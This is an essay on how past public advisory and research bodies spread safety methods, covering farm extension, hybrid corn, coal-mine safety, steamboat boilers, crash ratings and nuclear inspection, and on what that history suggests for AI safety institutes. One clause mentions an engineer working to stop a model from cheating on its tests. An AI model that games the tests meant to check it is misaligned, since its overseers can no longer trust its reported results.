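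Knapp tried this in 1903 at Terrell, Texas. A local committee of eight raised $1,000 ($900 in the Arkansas history) to cover a farmer's losses if Knapp's methods failed. Walter Porter then planted about 70 acres of cotton and corn as Knapp instructed. Bollworms damaged the cotton, and wind and hail damaged the corn, but Porter still estimated that he made $700 more than he would have with his old methods. The committee never had to pay him, according to Texas Escapes, a regional history magazine.

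The fund moved the risk away from the farmer who had to change his methods. The people who took on that risk stood to gain if he succeeded, because shops and banks in a farming town do better when farmers have money.

The Terrell demonstration was a weak experiment. It covered one farm in one season, and the $700 depended on Porter's own estimate of what he would otherwise have earned. It was much better as persuasion, because neighbours could look at the crop and question a man they knew. The Secretary of Agriculture also visited, while the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, was ruining farms elsewhere in Texas. Congress soon voted $250,000 to fight the weevil, and Knapp received part of it for demonstrations.

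About 7,000 farmers signed up in 1904. Each demonstrator grew 5 to 20 acres of cotton, and an agent visited at least once a month. Other farmers, called cooperators, received instructions by post and could watch the nearest demonstration. The Arkansas history reports that yields were usually at least twice the local average. Some of that gap probably came from the free seed and fertiliser that demonstrators received, and the farmers who volunteered may already have been better than average.

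Besides persuasion, Knapp's agents relied on pressure from bankers and merchants. Most southern farmers owed these creditors money, and the creditors could press them hard to adopt methods that would help them repay it. The farmers were also desperate, which made them unusually receptive to government advice. The demonstrations therefore deserve only part of the credit for what followed.

Private money helped the service grow. In 1908 a Rockefeller charity, the General Education Board, paid 85 of the 157 agents. When trade groups began to promote county agents in the North, it soon became clear that farmers there would object to agents under commercial control. Congress worded the Smith-Lever Act to keep wealthy individuals and outside organisations from supporting the work.

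### How hybrid corn spread

Hybrid corn is the most closely studied case of a new farm method. Breeders produce the seed by crossing inbred lines of corn. The plants yield more than ordinary corn, but farmers can't usefully save seed from them, so they have to buy new seed every year.

The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities for a study they published in 1943. Of the 259 farmers they analysed, all but two had adopted hybrid seed by 1941. The farmers had most often first heard of it from a seed salesman, but they most often named their neighbours as the main influence on their decision. Even after deciding to adopt it, almost none planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time. Ryan and Gross relied on what farmers remembered, sometimes from more than ten years before. Still, their results suggest that the county agent was only one of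 several influences on farmers, and not the strongest.

The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to explain why some parts of the country adopted hybrids earlier and faster than others. He fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each state and for smaller districts:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here *P*(*t*) is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year *t*, and exp is the exponential function. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The slope, *b*, measures how fast adoption climbs towards the ceiling. The constant *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later.

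With a ceiling of 100%, a slope of 1 and *a* equal to −4, adoption is about 2% in year 0, 12% in year 2, 50% in year 4 and 88% in year 6. Halving the slope doubles the time from 12% to 88%, from four years to eight. The yearly increase, *bP*(1 − *P*/*K*), is small at first because few people use the method, largest when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and small again at the end because few people are left to adopt it.

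Rearranging the formula gives ln(*P*/(*K* − *P*)) = *a* + *bt*. This is a straight line, so once Griliches had a ceiling *K* for a district, he could estimate *a* and *b* from its yearly figures. He could then ask why the numbers differed between districts.

When farmers in an area started planting hybrid corn depended largely on supply. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Seed companies went first to areas with a lot of corn, where they could expect to sell the most. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Public research stations changed this order in places. Hybrids spread north faster than south partly because the Minnesota and Wisconsin stations began hybrid research early.

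How quickly hybrid corn spread, and how much of the corn land it eventually covered, depended at least partly on profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere, so they added more bushels where yields were already high. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on a farm that normally harvests 50, but only 3 on one that harvests 20. Adoption was faster in high-yield areas and on farms with more acres of corn. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt had hybrid seed, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas adoption had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%. Many farmers there were right not to buy the new seed, because they would have lost money on it.

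Griliches admitted that he couldn't easily separate poor corn land from poor farmers, because the two usually went together. The western plains helped him distinguish them, since farmers there were slow to adopt without being especially poor. Much later, he recalled that he had never been quite happy with the curve itself, because it treats adoption as something that rises with time. He had tried an alternative in which profitability drove adoption directly.

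Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputed that higher yields explain why the earliest adopters planted hybrid corn. None of the sources that Griliches used for the 15 to 20% advantage covered 1932 to 1936, and Sutch argued that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. He gave more credit to a long publicity campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then showed farmers that one hybrid could survive dry weather, and later varieties yielded more.

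Sutch's paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, differs from the other account mainly on the years before 1937, when hybrids had reached only part of Iowa's corn land. Sutch accepted that better yields helped to keep adoption going afterwards. So publicity may have started a change that profit then sustained, although the head of the government department behind the publicity stood to gain from it.

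### Distance from the researchers

Kantor and Whalley (2019), in *Research Proximity and Productivity*, tested whether farms near a research station did better than farms further away. The stations opened at existing colleges, so the government had not chosen their sites for the new research programme. Kantor and Whalley found that being near a new station affected land productivity for about 20 years. The effect then declined and has now largely disappeared.

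They attribute the decline to extension, cars and telephones, all of which helped discoveries reach distant farms. This supports the case for extension but doesn't show how much of the decline extension caused, since a farmer with a car could drive to the station himself.

In Brazil, a farm's ecological similarity to the research site seems to have mattered more than its distance from it. NBER's *Public Agricultural R&D and Brazilian Economic Development* summarises a study of Embrapa, the country's public farm research body, which built centres in all of Brazil's ecological zones. Productivity rose most in places with ecology similar to that around Embrapa's laboratories. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Embrapa's work (roughly a typical difference between places) raised farm productivity by 12%.

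### Extension for factories

In the late 1980s NIST, the agency that houses the American AI institute, began to support centres that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. The network of centres became the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. An adviser might help a plant rearrange its production line, reduce waste or choose a new machine.

In a 1999 study, Ron Jarmin, an economist at the US Census Bureau, compared plants that used such centres with plants that didn't. He measured value added (roughly, what a plant earns from its products minus what it pays for materials and energy) per worker. Between 1987 and 1992, this grew by 3.4 to 16% more at the client plants, depending on the estimation method, or about 0.7 to 3% a year.

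The range is wide because plants choose whether to ask for help. The centres would look better than they are if well-run plants were more likely to ask, and worse if struggling plants were. Jarmin tried to correct for this statistically, but no such correction is as convincing as choosing at random which plants get help.

Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with census records for 1997 to 2007. They generally found gains in productivity and sales per worker in the second half of that period, with exceptions for some industries, plant sizes and types of service. Client plants were also more likely to survive. Productivity gains were most consistent at plants with fewer than 20 employees, which are the least likely to have their own specialist.

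Michela Giorcelli's 2019 study of postwar Italy allowed a better comparison. Under a Marshall Plan programme in the 1950s, the United States trained Italian managers at American factories and helped other Italian firms obtain modern machines. An unexpected cut in the American budget then excluded many eligible firms. Giorcelli compared firms that took part with similar firms that the cut had excluded, so the difference between them was less likely to come from the ambition of the managers who applied.

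Italian firms that sent managers to the United States for training performed better for at least 15 years. Firms that received only machines also improved, but their gains didn't last. The managers had learned methods, such as how to plan production and maintain equipment, that they could keep using after the machines were out of date. Their American hosts knew more than they did, and better management made the Italian firms more money.

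### Why extension often failed

From the mid-1970s the World Bank promoted a system called Training and Visit in dozens of developing countries. Specialists regularly trained field agents, who visited selected farmers on a fixed timetable, often every two weeks. Those farmers were supposed to pass the advice on to their neighbours. Because the timetable was fixed, supervisors could easily check whether an agent had turned up.

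Kenya adopted the system in the early 1980s, and an early study by Bindlish and Evenson found remarkably high returns. In 1999, Gautam and Anderson re-examined the same data and found errors in it. When they accounted more fully for differences between regions, they could not establish that the system had produced a positive return. It may still have had some benefit. The World Bank had used Kenya's apparent success to support similar projects elsewhere in Africa.

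Anderson and Feder give the general reasons for such disappointments in *Agricultural Extension: Good Intentions and Hard Realities* (2004). Farmers are numerous and scattered, which makes visits expensive. A farmer's gains from advice also depend on prices, credit and roads, which extension agents can't control. Governments give agents other duties, such as collecting statistics, and often fail to keep paying for fuel and travel after a project ends. Links with researchers can be weak, so agents have little new to offer.

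Accountability is the most fundamental problem that Anderson and Feder describe. A harvest depends on so much besides advice that neither farmers nor ministers can easily tell a good extension agent from a bad one. Managers therefore count visits and meetings, and agents learn to produce them. Politicians who can't see results have little reason to defend the budget.

Many of these problems persist. Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju write in *Grounding AI in practice* that the recommended ratio is about 500 farmers per extension staff member, but that many countries have closer to 5,000. Farmers seldom help evaluate the service, and some advisers tie their advice to the sale of a product.

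Farm extension services had too many farms to reach, but a small team from an AI safety institute can visit every frontier developer in a country. Accountability is still a problem, because counts of evaluations or consortium members, like counts of farm visits, measure activity rather than results. A record of what each developer changed would be better, especially if compared with what a similar developer did in the same period without the institute's help.

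### When the producer knows more

Farm extension worked best when the adviser had something the producer lacked. No single farmer could afford to breed new corn or compare 20 varieties over ten years. A station could do both, and an agent could bring the results to the farm.

Frontier AI developers mostly know more about their own systems than the state does. A government researcher who wants to improve a company's alignment training may have to learn from its engineers how that training works. Institutes know some things that a developer may not, such as secret details about weapons or how a similar safeguard failed at another company. This knowledge helps them find certain faults, but it helps much less in teaching a company how to train its models.

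Farmers also gained from adopting good seed, and Griliches's results show how much that gain mattered. If developers respond to profit as corn growers did, alignment windfalls should spread quickly, while methods with a large alignment tax should spread slowly and level off well before every developer adopts them. Better advice would help developers who had misjudged the cost, but it would not persuade those who had correctly calculated that the method would lose them money. A farmer in western Kansas who kept his old seed made a sensible choice that harmed nobody, but a developer that rejects an expensive filter may be making a choice that is sensible for itself and dangerous for other people.

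Farmers also have less reason than frontier AI developers to hide their methods from each other. A single corn farmer is too small to affect the price of corn, so he loses almost nothing by letting his neighbour see how he grew a better crop. Demonstration depends on that openness. Two frontier developers compete for the same customers, and either might lose business by showing the other how it trains its models.

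There are also too few AI developers for adoption to follow a smooth curve. With five developers, each decision moves the adoption rate by 20 percentage points, and a single chief executive can keep it at 80%. That rate brings most of the benefit in farming, but it might bring very little for a safeguard against misuse, because people who want to misuse a model can use the fifth developer's. An institute that relied on persuasion would have to win over even the least willing company, a problem that public safety bureaus have also faced in other industries.

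AI safety methods would also have to spread faster than farming methods did. Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on less than 1% of their corn land in 1933 and more than 99% in 1943, which people at the time considered very fast. But AI developers may replace their best models several times a year, so a method that took ten years to spread would reach many of them too late for the models it was designed for.

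### Where the model still fits

The Iowa yield tests may be the part of the farm system most useful for AI safety. The state's experiment station divided Iowa into 12 districts. In each district, a volunteer farmer planted several varieties in adjacent fields, grew them all the same way and reported the yields. Sutch collected 166 comparisons between hybrids and older varieties from 1926 to 1940, and the hybrids yielded at least 1% more in all but two. The station had to make sure that everyone ran the same test and then publish the results, which didn't require it to know more about farming than its volunteers did.

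An institute could organise something similar among developers. Each company would apply the same safety method to a small model of its own, train a second copy without it, and run both copies through the same tests. It would report the difference between the two in harmful answers, refusals of legitimate requests and cost. The models would never leave the companies. The institute could publish how much the method helped on average and how far the results varied, without saying which company got which result.

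Such trials would have the same two weaknesses as the corn tests. Participants measure their own results, so the institute would need to check some of them. Test conditions can also be unusually good, which is partly why Griliches rejected the station data in his thesis. Test plots in Iowa averaged about 80 bushels an acre when the state average was around 40, and those in North Carolina averaged more than 100 when the state average was about 30. Similarly, a method that works on a small research model may do much less for a large commercial one. Developers would still learn more from an imperfect shared trial than from each company's claims about its own method.

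The Terrell fund could also be adapted. A developer might be willing to try a new training method on one of its smaller models but fear that the model will become worse at programming. A public or charitable fund could promise to pay for retraining if the model's score on a programming test fell by more than 2%. The two sides would have to agree on the test beforehand, because otherwise the developer could exaggerate its loss. This might work for a trial that costs tens of thousands of pounds, but not for training a frontier model, which would cost more than an institute's entire grant budget.

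Ordinary extension suits small developers and companies that adapt open-weight models better than it suits frontier developers. They are more numerous and often lack specialists, much like the small plants that gained from manufacturing advice. Many would save money by using a tested method instead of inventing one, though they might need help adapting it. Seed companies served the richest corn areas first, and public stations helped bring suitable hybrids to areas where the companies stood to profit less. An institute could do the same for developers too small to interest a commercial safety firm, or for languages in which existing filters work badly.

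Passing questions from the field back to researchers would be useful even with the largest companies. An engineer who has spent three months trying to stop a model from cheating on its tests may know a better research question than anyone in a ministry. An institute could collect such questions in confidence from several developers and give grants for work on those that keep coming up. Davis and colleagues describe the better extension agents as building trust face to face and learning from farmers as well as instructing them, and it would help if institute staff did the same with developers.

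### Extension for businesses that use AI

In *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?*, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) proposed a modern version of the 1914 law, under which Congress would direct public universities to run "AI Extension" programmes for small businesses. Staff would visit local communities to show owners how to use AI for tasks such as buying supplies and hiring. They would also teach owners to recognise exaggerated claims and to notice when a hiring tool favours applicants for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

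Frazier's proposal is a much closer match to the farm system because it concerns companies that use AI, not those that train frontier models. A shop owner usually knows less about AI than a university specialist, has many peers in the same position, and can gain from good advice. A university adviser also has no product to sell, unlike the large technology companies that Frazier fears small firms will come to depend on.

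Cost would be a serious obstacle. The United States has more than 30 million small businesses, most of them without employees. At one adviser for every 500 businesses, the ratio that Davis and colleagues give for farmers, a programme would need more than 60,000 advisers, so it would have to rely on group classes and online material or serve only some of these firms. Frazier does not estimate the cost. Advisers would also have to keep up with products that change every few months, whereas a county agent could spend years teaching the same way of preparing soil.

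AI Extension might affect developers indirectly. An owner who had learned how an agent that can act on its own differs from an assistant that answers questions might ask a supplier what the agent could do with the firm's bank account. If enough customers asked, suppliers would have a commercial reason to test this. But owners would need results they could compare across products, as Iowa's farmers could compare yields once the station had published them.

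## Public safety research in other privately run industries

Coal-mine owners had more reason than farmers to ignore good advice, because the safety methods they paid for mostly protected their miners, while farmers who planted better seed kept the extra corn. For three decades, the US Bureau of Mines urged owners to adopt methods it had tested but had no right to enter their mines. Congress gave it the power to inspect mines in 1941 and to enforce some rules in 1952, so its history allows a rough comparison of advice, inspection and enforcement in one industry.

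### A bureau that needed permission to enter

In December 1907, an explosion killed 362 men and boys at Monongah, West Virginia, and another killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania 13 days later. *A Century of Bureau of Mines/NIOSH Explosives Research* (Mainiero and Verakis) counts 111 American coal-mine explosions between 1901 and 1910 that each killed at least five people, and 3,316 deaths in all. *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010) reports that about 3.9 of every 1,000 American coal miners died at work in 1910, compared with 1.7 in England.

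The economic historian Mark Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, traces much of this gap to mining methods and law. American coal was cheap and close to the surface, so owners used methods that needed a lot of blasting. Miners worked in separate rooms, where foremen could hardly supervise them, and most were paid by the ton. Deaths also cost employers little. Around 1900, only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received any money, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

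Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910. William Graebner's *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* describes it as the product of a political compromise among miners, mine operators, inspectors, scientists and others. The law denied the Bureau's staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines, and they could investigate an explosion only if state or mine officials agreed. The Bureau was to do research and publish it, while the states were to inspect mines and the owners were to make improvements that had been shown to be practicable. The British and American AI institutes began with much the same division of labour.

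The Bureau first had to establish whether coal dust could explode without gas present. Many people in mining believed it could not, and miners used loose coal dust to pack explosives into drill holes. The CDC, which inherited this research, says in its *History of the Mining Program* that the practice had cost many thousands of lives. The Bureau dug a full-sized experimental mine at Bruceton, near Pittsburgh, and on 30 October 1911 it set off a coal-dust explosion there in air that contained no flammable gas. More than 1,200 people visited the mine and saw the demonstration.

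### Safer explosives

Miners traditionally blasted coal with black powder, which burns with a long, hot flame that can ignite gas or dust. Government chemists looked for explosives with a shorter, cooler flame. They called those that passed their tests "permissible" and published the first list in 1909. In 1912, the Bureau ran more than 10,000 tests and added 32 explosives to the list.

Coal mines took decades to switch to permissible explosives, which made up about 1% of the explosives they used in 1907 and about 10% in 1910. Black powder use didn't peak until 1917. Breslin gives two dates for when permissible explosives reached half of the total, 1929 and 1940, and the later one may include surface mines, where a flame is less dangerous. Even in 1940, mines that still used some non-permissible explosives produced about 52% of underground bituminous (soft) coal. Black powder remained legal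 in some underground mines until 1966.

### Rock dust

A small gas explosion in a coal mine can turn into a disaster when its blast stirs up coal dust further along the tunnel. The dust catches fire and explodes, stirring up more dust. To stop this chain reaction, workers use rock-dusting, which means spreading powdered rock, usually limestone, over the floor, walls and roof. The blast lifts the powdered rock together with the coal dust, and the rock absorbs enough heat to put out the flame.

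A Bureau engineer recommended rock dust in 1911, drawing on British experiments, and a private mine in Colorado was among the first to use it. By 1922 tests at Bruceton had confirmed that rock dust could stop explosions. The tests persuaded at least some experts, including the former Bureau engineer who wrote *Rock Dusting in the West*. He had believed firmly in wetting the coal until he saw rock dust stop violent explosions in the experimental mine.

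Breslin's figures show how far owners of underground bituminous mines had adopted it:

| Year | Share of mines using rock dust | Share of coal output from those mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| 1940 | 9.1% | 55.7% |
| 1950 | 29.7% | 84.5% |

The two columns differ so much because large companies adopted rock dust first. In the mid-1930s, mines that used it averaged 288 underground workers, compared with 62 at other mines, according to the Bureau of Mines' *Use Of Rock Dust In Bituminous-Coal Mines, 1930-38*. An institute judging the campaign in 1940 would have called it a failure if it counted only companies, but a partial success if it counted only tons of coal.

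Both counts overstate how many miners had real protection, because many owners dusted only the haulage tunnels and left other passages through which an explosion could travel. The Bureau of Mines estimated in *Rock-Dust Does Stop or Limit Mine Explosions* that owners had thoroughly dusted probably fewer than 50 of the country's 6,000 or so coal mines. The situation was hardly better in 1940. Edward Wieck, a coal miner with 25 years' experience, studied that year's disasters for the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* (1942). He found that only a tenth of the 481 mines that claimed to use rock dust used it adequately.

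In 1928, Harrington and Owings wrote in *Rock Dusting by Hand Method* that people in coal mining already generally believed in rock dust but that almost no mines had adequate protection, so ignorance doesn't explain the lack of protection.

### What safety cost the owner

Harrington (1928), in *Status Of Rock-Dusting In The United States*, put the cost of thorough dusting at no more than about one cent per ton of coal in most cases. A rough calculation suggests why owners hesitated despite this seemingly trivial cost.

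American mines produced about 500 million tons in 1910, so dusting all of them would have cost about $5 million a year. In the preceding decade, major explosions had killed about 330 miners a year. If rock dust had prevented all of those deaths, owners would have paid about $15,000 for each life saved. Aldrich reports that a worker's death once cost a railroad perhaps $200, and about $2,000 after Congress changed the law in 1908. At a similar cost per death, a mine owner would have saved money by not dusting.

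The calculation mixes figures from different years and leaves out damage to the mine and lost production. Wieck argued that prevention was cheaper than explosions in the long run, once owners counted compensation and damage. He may have been right about large mines with a lot of gas. But there were about 11 major explosions a year among 15,000 mines, so the average mine would have had one roughly every 1,350 years, and many owners of small mines must have expected never to see one.

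Dusting also took time. Some highly mechanised mines ran three shifts a day, so crews could spread dust only on idle days or by giving up some minutes of production at the end of each shift.

Owners were much quicker to adopt safety equipment that paid for itself. All six mines that had major explosions in 1940 had replaced open-flame lamps with electric cap lamps, which can't ignite gas in normal use. The companies charged miners a daily fee for the lamps, and Wieck thought most companies made a good profit on them.

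Roof bolts are a better example. These steel rods clamp together the layers of rock above a tunnel, and they replaced many of the wooden posts that had held up the roof. The Bureau helped one company test them in 1947, and by 1957 mines with roof bolts produced more than half of all underground bituminous coal. Rock dust had taken well over 20 years to reach that share. Bolts reduced injuries from falling rock, but they also left more room for large machines, much like an alignment windfall. Federal inspectors could enter mines by then, which may also have helped bolts spread.

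Insurance could also have given mine owners a financial reason to use rock dust. Most states introduced compensation for injured workers between 1911 and 1921, and employers bought insurance to cover it. *Rock-Dusting a Pennsylvania Coal Mine* (Owning, 1931) reports that the body that set insurance rates in Pennsylvania gave mines credit for rock-dusting, under strict conditions. But Aldrich notes that small companies generally paid about the same premium whatever their accident record, so their owners gained little from being careful.

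### Whether the Bureau saved lives

Explosions became less deadly while the Bureau relied on giving advice. The Bureau of Mines' *Dust Hazards And Their Control In Mining* reported that deaths from explosions and fires had fallen by more than 75% since the Bureau's first years. It attributed this largely, but "by no means wholly", to rock dust, which it credited with saving at least 200 lives a year. The Bureau's estimate of its own success deserves some suspicion, but Aldrich, who had no stake in it, also concludes that explosions declined because of technologies the Bureau developed.

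Other changes probably helped. Several states passed stricter mining laws, some on the Bureau's advice, and compensation made deaths more expensive for mine operators. Demand for coal collapsed in the Depression, so fewer men worked underground. The yearly figures also vary too much to show a reliable trend over a few years. Major disasters of all kinds killed 145 coal miners in 1932, seven in 1933 and 277 in 1940.

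The Bureau achieved much less against the hazard that killed the most miners. Mark and Barczak report in *Impact of Ground Control Research on the Safety of Underground Coal Miners* that falling rock and coal killed about 50,000 American coal miners during the twentieth century, more than all other underground accidents combined. These accidents usually killed one or two men at a time and rarely made national news. In July 1933 the Bureau suspended its research on them for lack of money.

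Some mines also treated a safety device as a reason to take less care elsewhere. Wieck reported that many operators had neglected ventilation after they introduced electric lamps, as British owners had after the first safety lamp in 1816. The Nelms mine in Ohio, where 31 men died in 1940, used electric drills of an approved type, but investigators found eight of the ten bolts missing from the drills' switchboxes. A repairman explained that it was quicker to undo two bolts than ten.

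### Inspection in 1941 and enforcement in 1952

The Bureau had long kept its findings about individual mines secret. In 1932 its staff wrote 204 reports on inspections that operators had allowed. The Bureau published none of them and withheld more than half even from the operators. The secrecy probably helped its staff get into mines, but it kept miners from learning what inspectors thought of the mines they worked in. The Secretary of the Interior didn't order the Bureau to publish its reports on disasters until 1940, after protests from the miners' union.

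A bill for federal inspection was already before Congress. Mine operators opposed it, as did the heads of state mining departments and several governors, who said it would duplicate the states' work. It stalled in the House of Representatives. More disasters followed in 1940. One congressman who had opposed the bill introduced it in 1941, after an explosion in his home district, and Congress passed it that spring.

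Federal inspectors could now enter any coal mine and publish what they found, but they still could not order an owner to do anything. Over the next four and a half years, according to Breslin, owners followed about 200,000 of the inspectors' recommendations, or 35%. Nobody knows how many of these improvements owners would have made anyway, and the total counts replacing a missing sign the same as installing a new fan.

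In December 1951, an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine in Illinois killed 119 men. Investigators believed that poor rock-dusting contributed to it. Congress then gave the Bureau limited powers of enforcement. Owners had to use enough rock dust to make the dust in their mines at least 65% incombustible. Inspectors could issue notices of violation and order everyone out of a mine in imminent danger. Owners faced a fine for ignoring such an order or refusing to let inspectors in, but still not for breaking the safety rules themselves.

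In the first year under this law, more than 1,500 mines used rock dust for the first time, three times as many as had claimed to use it in 1940. More than 1,200 stopped using black powder, and about 2,300 installed main ventilating fans. The Bureau had been recommending most of these measures for decades.

The timing strongly suggests that enforcement made the difference. But the disaster must also have frightened some owners into acting, and the figures don't measure how well they spread the dust. Explosions also continued after the law passed. One at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in 1968 and led Congress to pass a much stronger law the next year. Richmond, Price and colleagues (1983), in *Historical Summary of Coal Mine Explosions in the United States, 1959-81*, credit that law and another passed in 1977 with reducing deaths and disasters.

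Those 40 years of research were still useful to the enforcers. When Congress decided to require rock dust, the Bureau could tell it how much a mine needed, and mine owners could use the Bureau's explosives list to buy safer explosives.

### Steamboat boilers

The American government paid for safety research long before it had a Bureau of Mines. In the 1830s steamboat boilers often burst, scalding or drowning passengers. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to find out why.

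A committee led by the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache built a small boiler with glass windows and tested popular theories of why boilers exploded. According to one, water touching red-hot metal broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. The experiments did not support this theory. They showed that an ordinary, gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently, so sound metal, working safety valves and competent engineers could prevent many of the accidents. The committee reported in 1836 and proposed a law.

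Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 that required boiler inspections but gave inspectors no clear standard, so a careless inspector could approve almost any boiler. By 1848, according to a Patent Office count, explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people. A law passed in 1852 set a maximum pressure and required each boiler to be tested yearly with water above its working pressure. It also required engineers and pilots on passenger boats to hold a licence.

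An effective law came 16 years after the report and required no new science. Even this stronger law depended on how people applied it. In 1865 the boilers of the overcrowded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people.

### Crash-test ratings

The US road safety agency began publishing crash-test results for individual car models in 1979. It drove cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, five more than the legal safety standard then required, and measured the forces on the dummies inside. Since the 1994 model year, it has summarised the results as a rating of one to five stars.

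A manufacturer could legally sell a car that did badly, but buyers could now see that a rival's car had done better. Charles Kahane's analysis for the agency, *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), examined collisions between cars that had done well in the test and cars that had done badly. The driver of the better car was about 20 to 25% less likely to die. This is good evidence that the test measured real differences in safety, but it doesn't show how much of the later improvement in cars came from publishing the results.

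The agency also had an advantage that AI institutes lack. It could buy each car from a dealer, so it didn't have to ask the manufacturer for access or for permission to publish.

Car buyers care about safety ratings because they usually ride in the cars they buy. An AI company's customers benefit much less from a filter that protects strangers from a biological weapon. Published scores might therefore work better for faults that hurt the customer, such as an agent that leaks a company's passwords. Ratings also stop distinguishing products once they all score well. By the mid-2000s, nearly all new cars earned four or five stars in the frontal test, and the agency made its tests harder starting with 2011 models.

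### The back-pain guideline

In 1989 Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), partly to write guidelines for doctors. Its panels reviewed the published studies of a treatment and advised when to use it. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute back pain. The panel found that most patients recover within about a month without special treatment and that few benefit from early surgery.

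Some back surgeons were furious about the guideline. They had already objected to agency-funded research that found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back. Some helped organise a lobbying campaign against the agency, and a company that made screws for the operation went to court to try to block the guideline. In 1995 the House of Representatives voted to end the agency's funding. The Senate kept the agency funded but cut its budget by more than 20%. The agency soon stopped writing guidelines and left that work to others, and in 1999 Congress removed the word "Policy" from its name.

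AHCPR had no regulatory power, but it was still drawn into political fights. The surgeons it advised found its guidance threatening enough to go after its budget, even though the agency could not stop them from operating. The new Republican majority also wanted to shrink government, and some of its members associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health reform.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

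After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which some people want to copy for AI. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give the plant a grade. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

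The companies have a strong common interest in each other's safety, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees made this the theme of his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules in those years, so INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement.

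Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest how much INPO relied on the regulator's legal power to get companies to act on its criticism. For several years INPO's inspectors criticised the way the company ran the plant, and its managers did little about it. In March 1987 the Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and the company's top executives left within about a year.

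### Two measured comparisons

Each of these histories covers a single body, so it is hard to say what would have happened without it. Two studies, one of expert advice and one of inspection, come closer to measuring that.

From 1977 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, held consensus conferences on disputed treatments. A panel of experts heard evidence in public for a day or two and then issued recommendations. Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues (1987), in *Effects of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program on Physician Practice*, used hospital records from Washington State to compare how doctors had treated patients before and after each of 12 recommendations. These came from four conferences, on subjects such as breast cancer and caesarean births.

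The conferences reached their intended doctors moderately well but mostly failed to change what those doctors did. They addressed the whole country at once, which left no unaffected hospitals to compare. Even without a comparison group, a large effect should have been visible in the records, but mostly wasn't.

Workplace inspections are hard to study because inspectors tend to go where someone has complained or been hurt. Those workplaces may have more injuries than others even if the inspections help. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), the usual statistical comparisons can therefore produce highly inaccurate results.

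California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which let researchers measure the effects of inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced jobs, wages or sales, or put firms out of business.

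A 9% fall in injuries is modest, but each inspection is a small intervention. The result shows that inspections of this kind prevented some injuries, and it is much stronger evidence than the history of any one agency. California's inspectors could fine employers, however, so it doesn't show that advice without legal force would have done the same.

The two studies can't show how much better inspection is than advice, because the doctors received general recommendations while the inspectors pointed to employers' own machines. A private report from an AI institute to a developer falls between the two, because it is specific, like an inspector's findings, but the developer can ignore it without a penalty.

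### How famous cases can mislead

In most of these cases, people who already knew about a safer method adopted it slowly when it cost them money. Better knowledge made a large difference once something such as a law, a buyer's choice or an insurer's discount gave them a reason to act. Governments generally created that reason only after many people had died.

That pattern may look stronger than it is, because disasters leave historians plenty of hearings, newspaper reports and official investigations to work with. There is little to write about when owners adopt a safer method within a few years because someone showed them that it works. Roof bolts spread quickly and probably prevented a great many deaths, but far fewer people outside mining have heard of them than of Monongah. A list of well-known cases will therefore include too many in which persuasion failed until the law changed.

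Research bodies that achieved nothing can also disappear from the record. A government laboratory that tested a safety valve nobody bought, and then lost its funding, is unlikely to have a written history. Breslin's account of the Bureau came from its successor, which had reason to emphasize the Bureau's successes.

Reforms that follow a disaster also tend to look more effective than they are. Governments act after an exceptionally bad year, and the next year will probably be less bad whatever they do. American coal-mine disasters killed more people in 1940 than in any year since 1928. Fatalities fell in 1941, but that year's inspection law probably explains little of the drop, because it took effect only in October.

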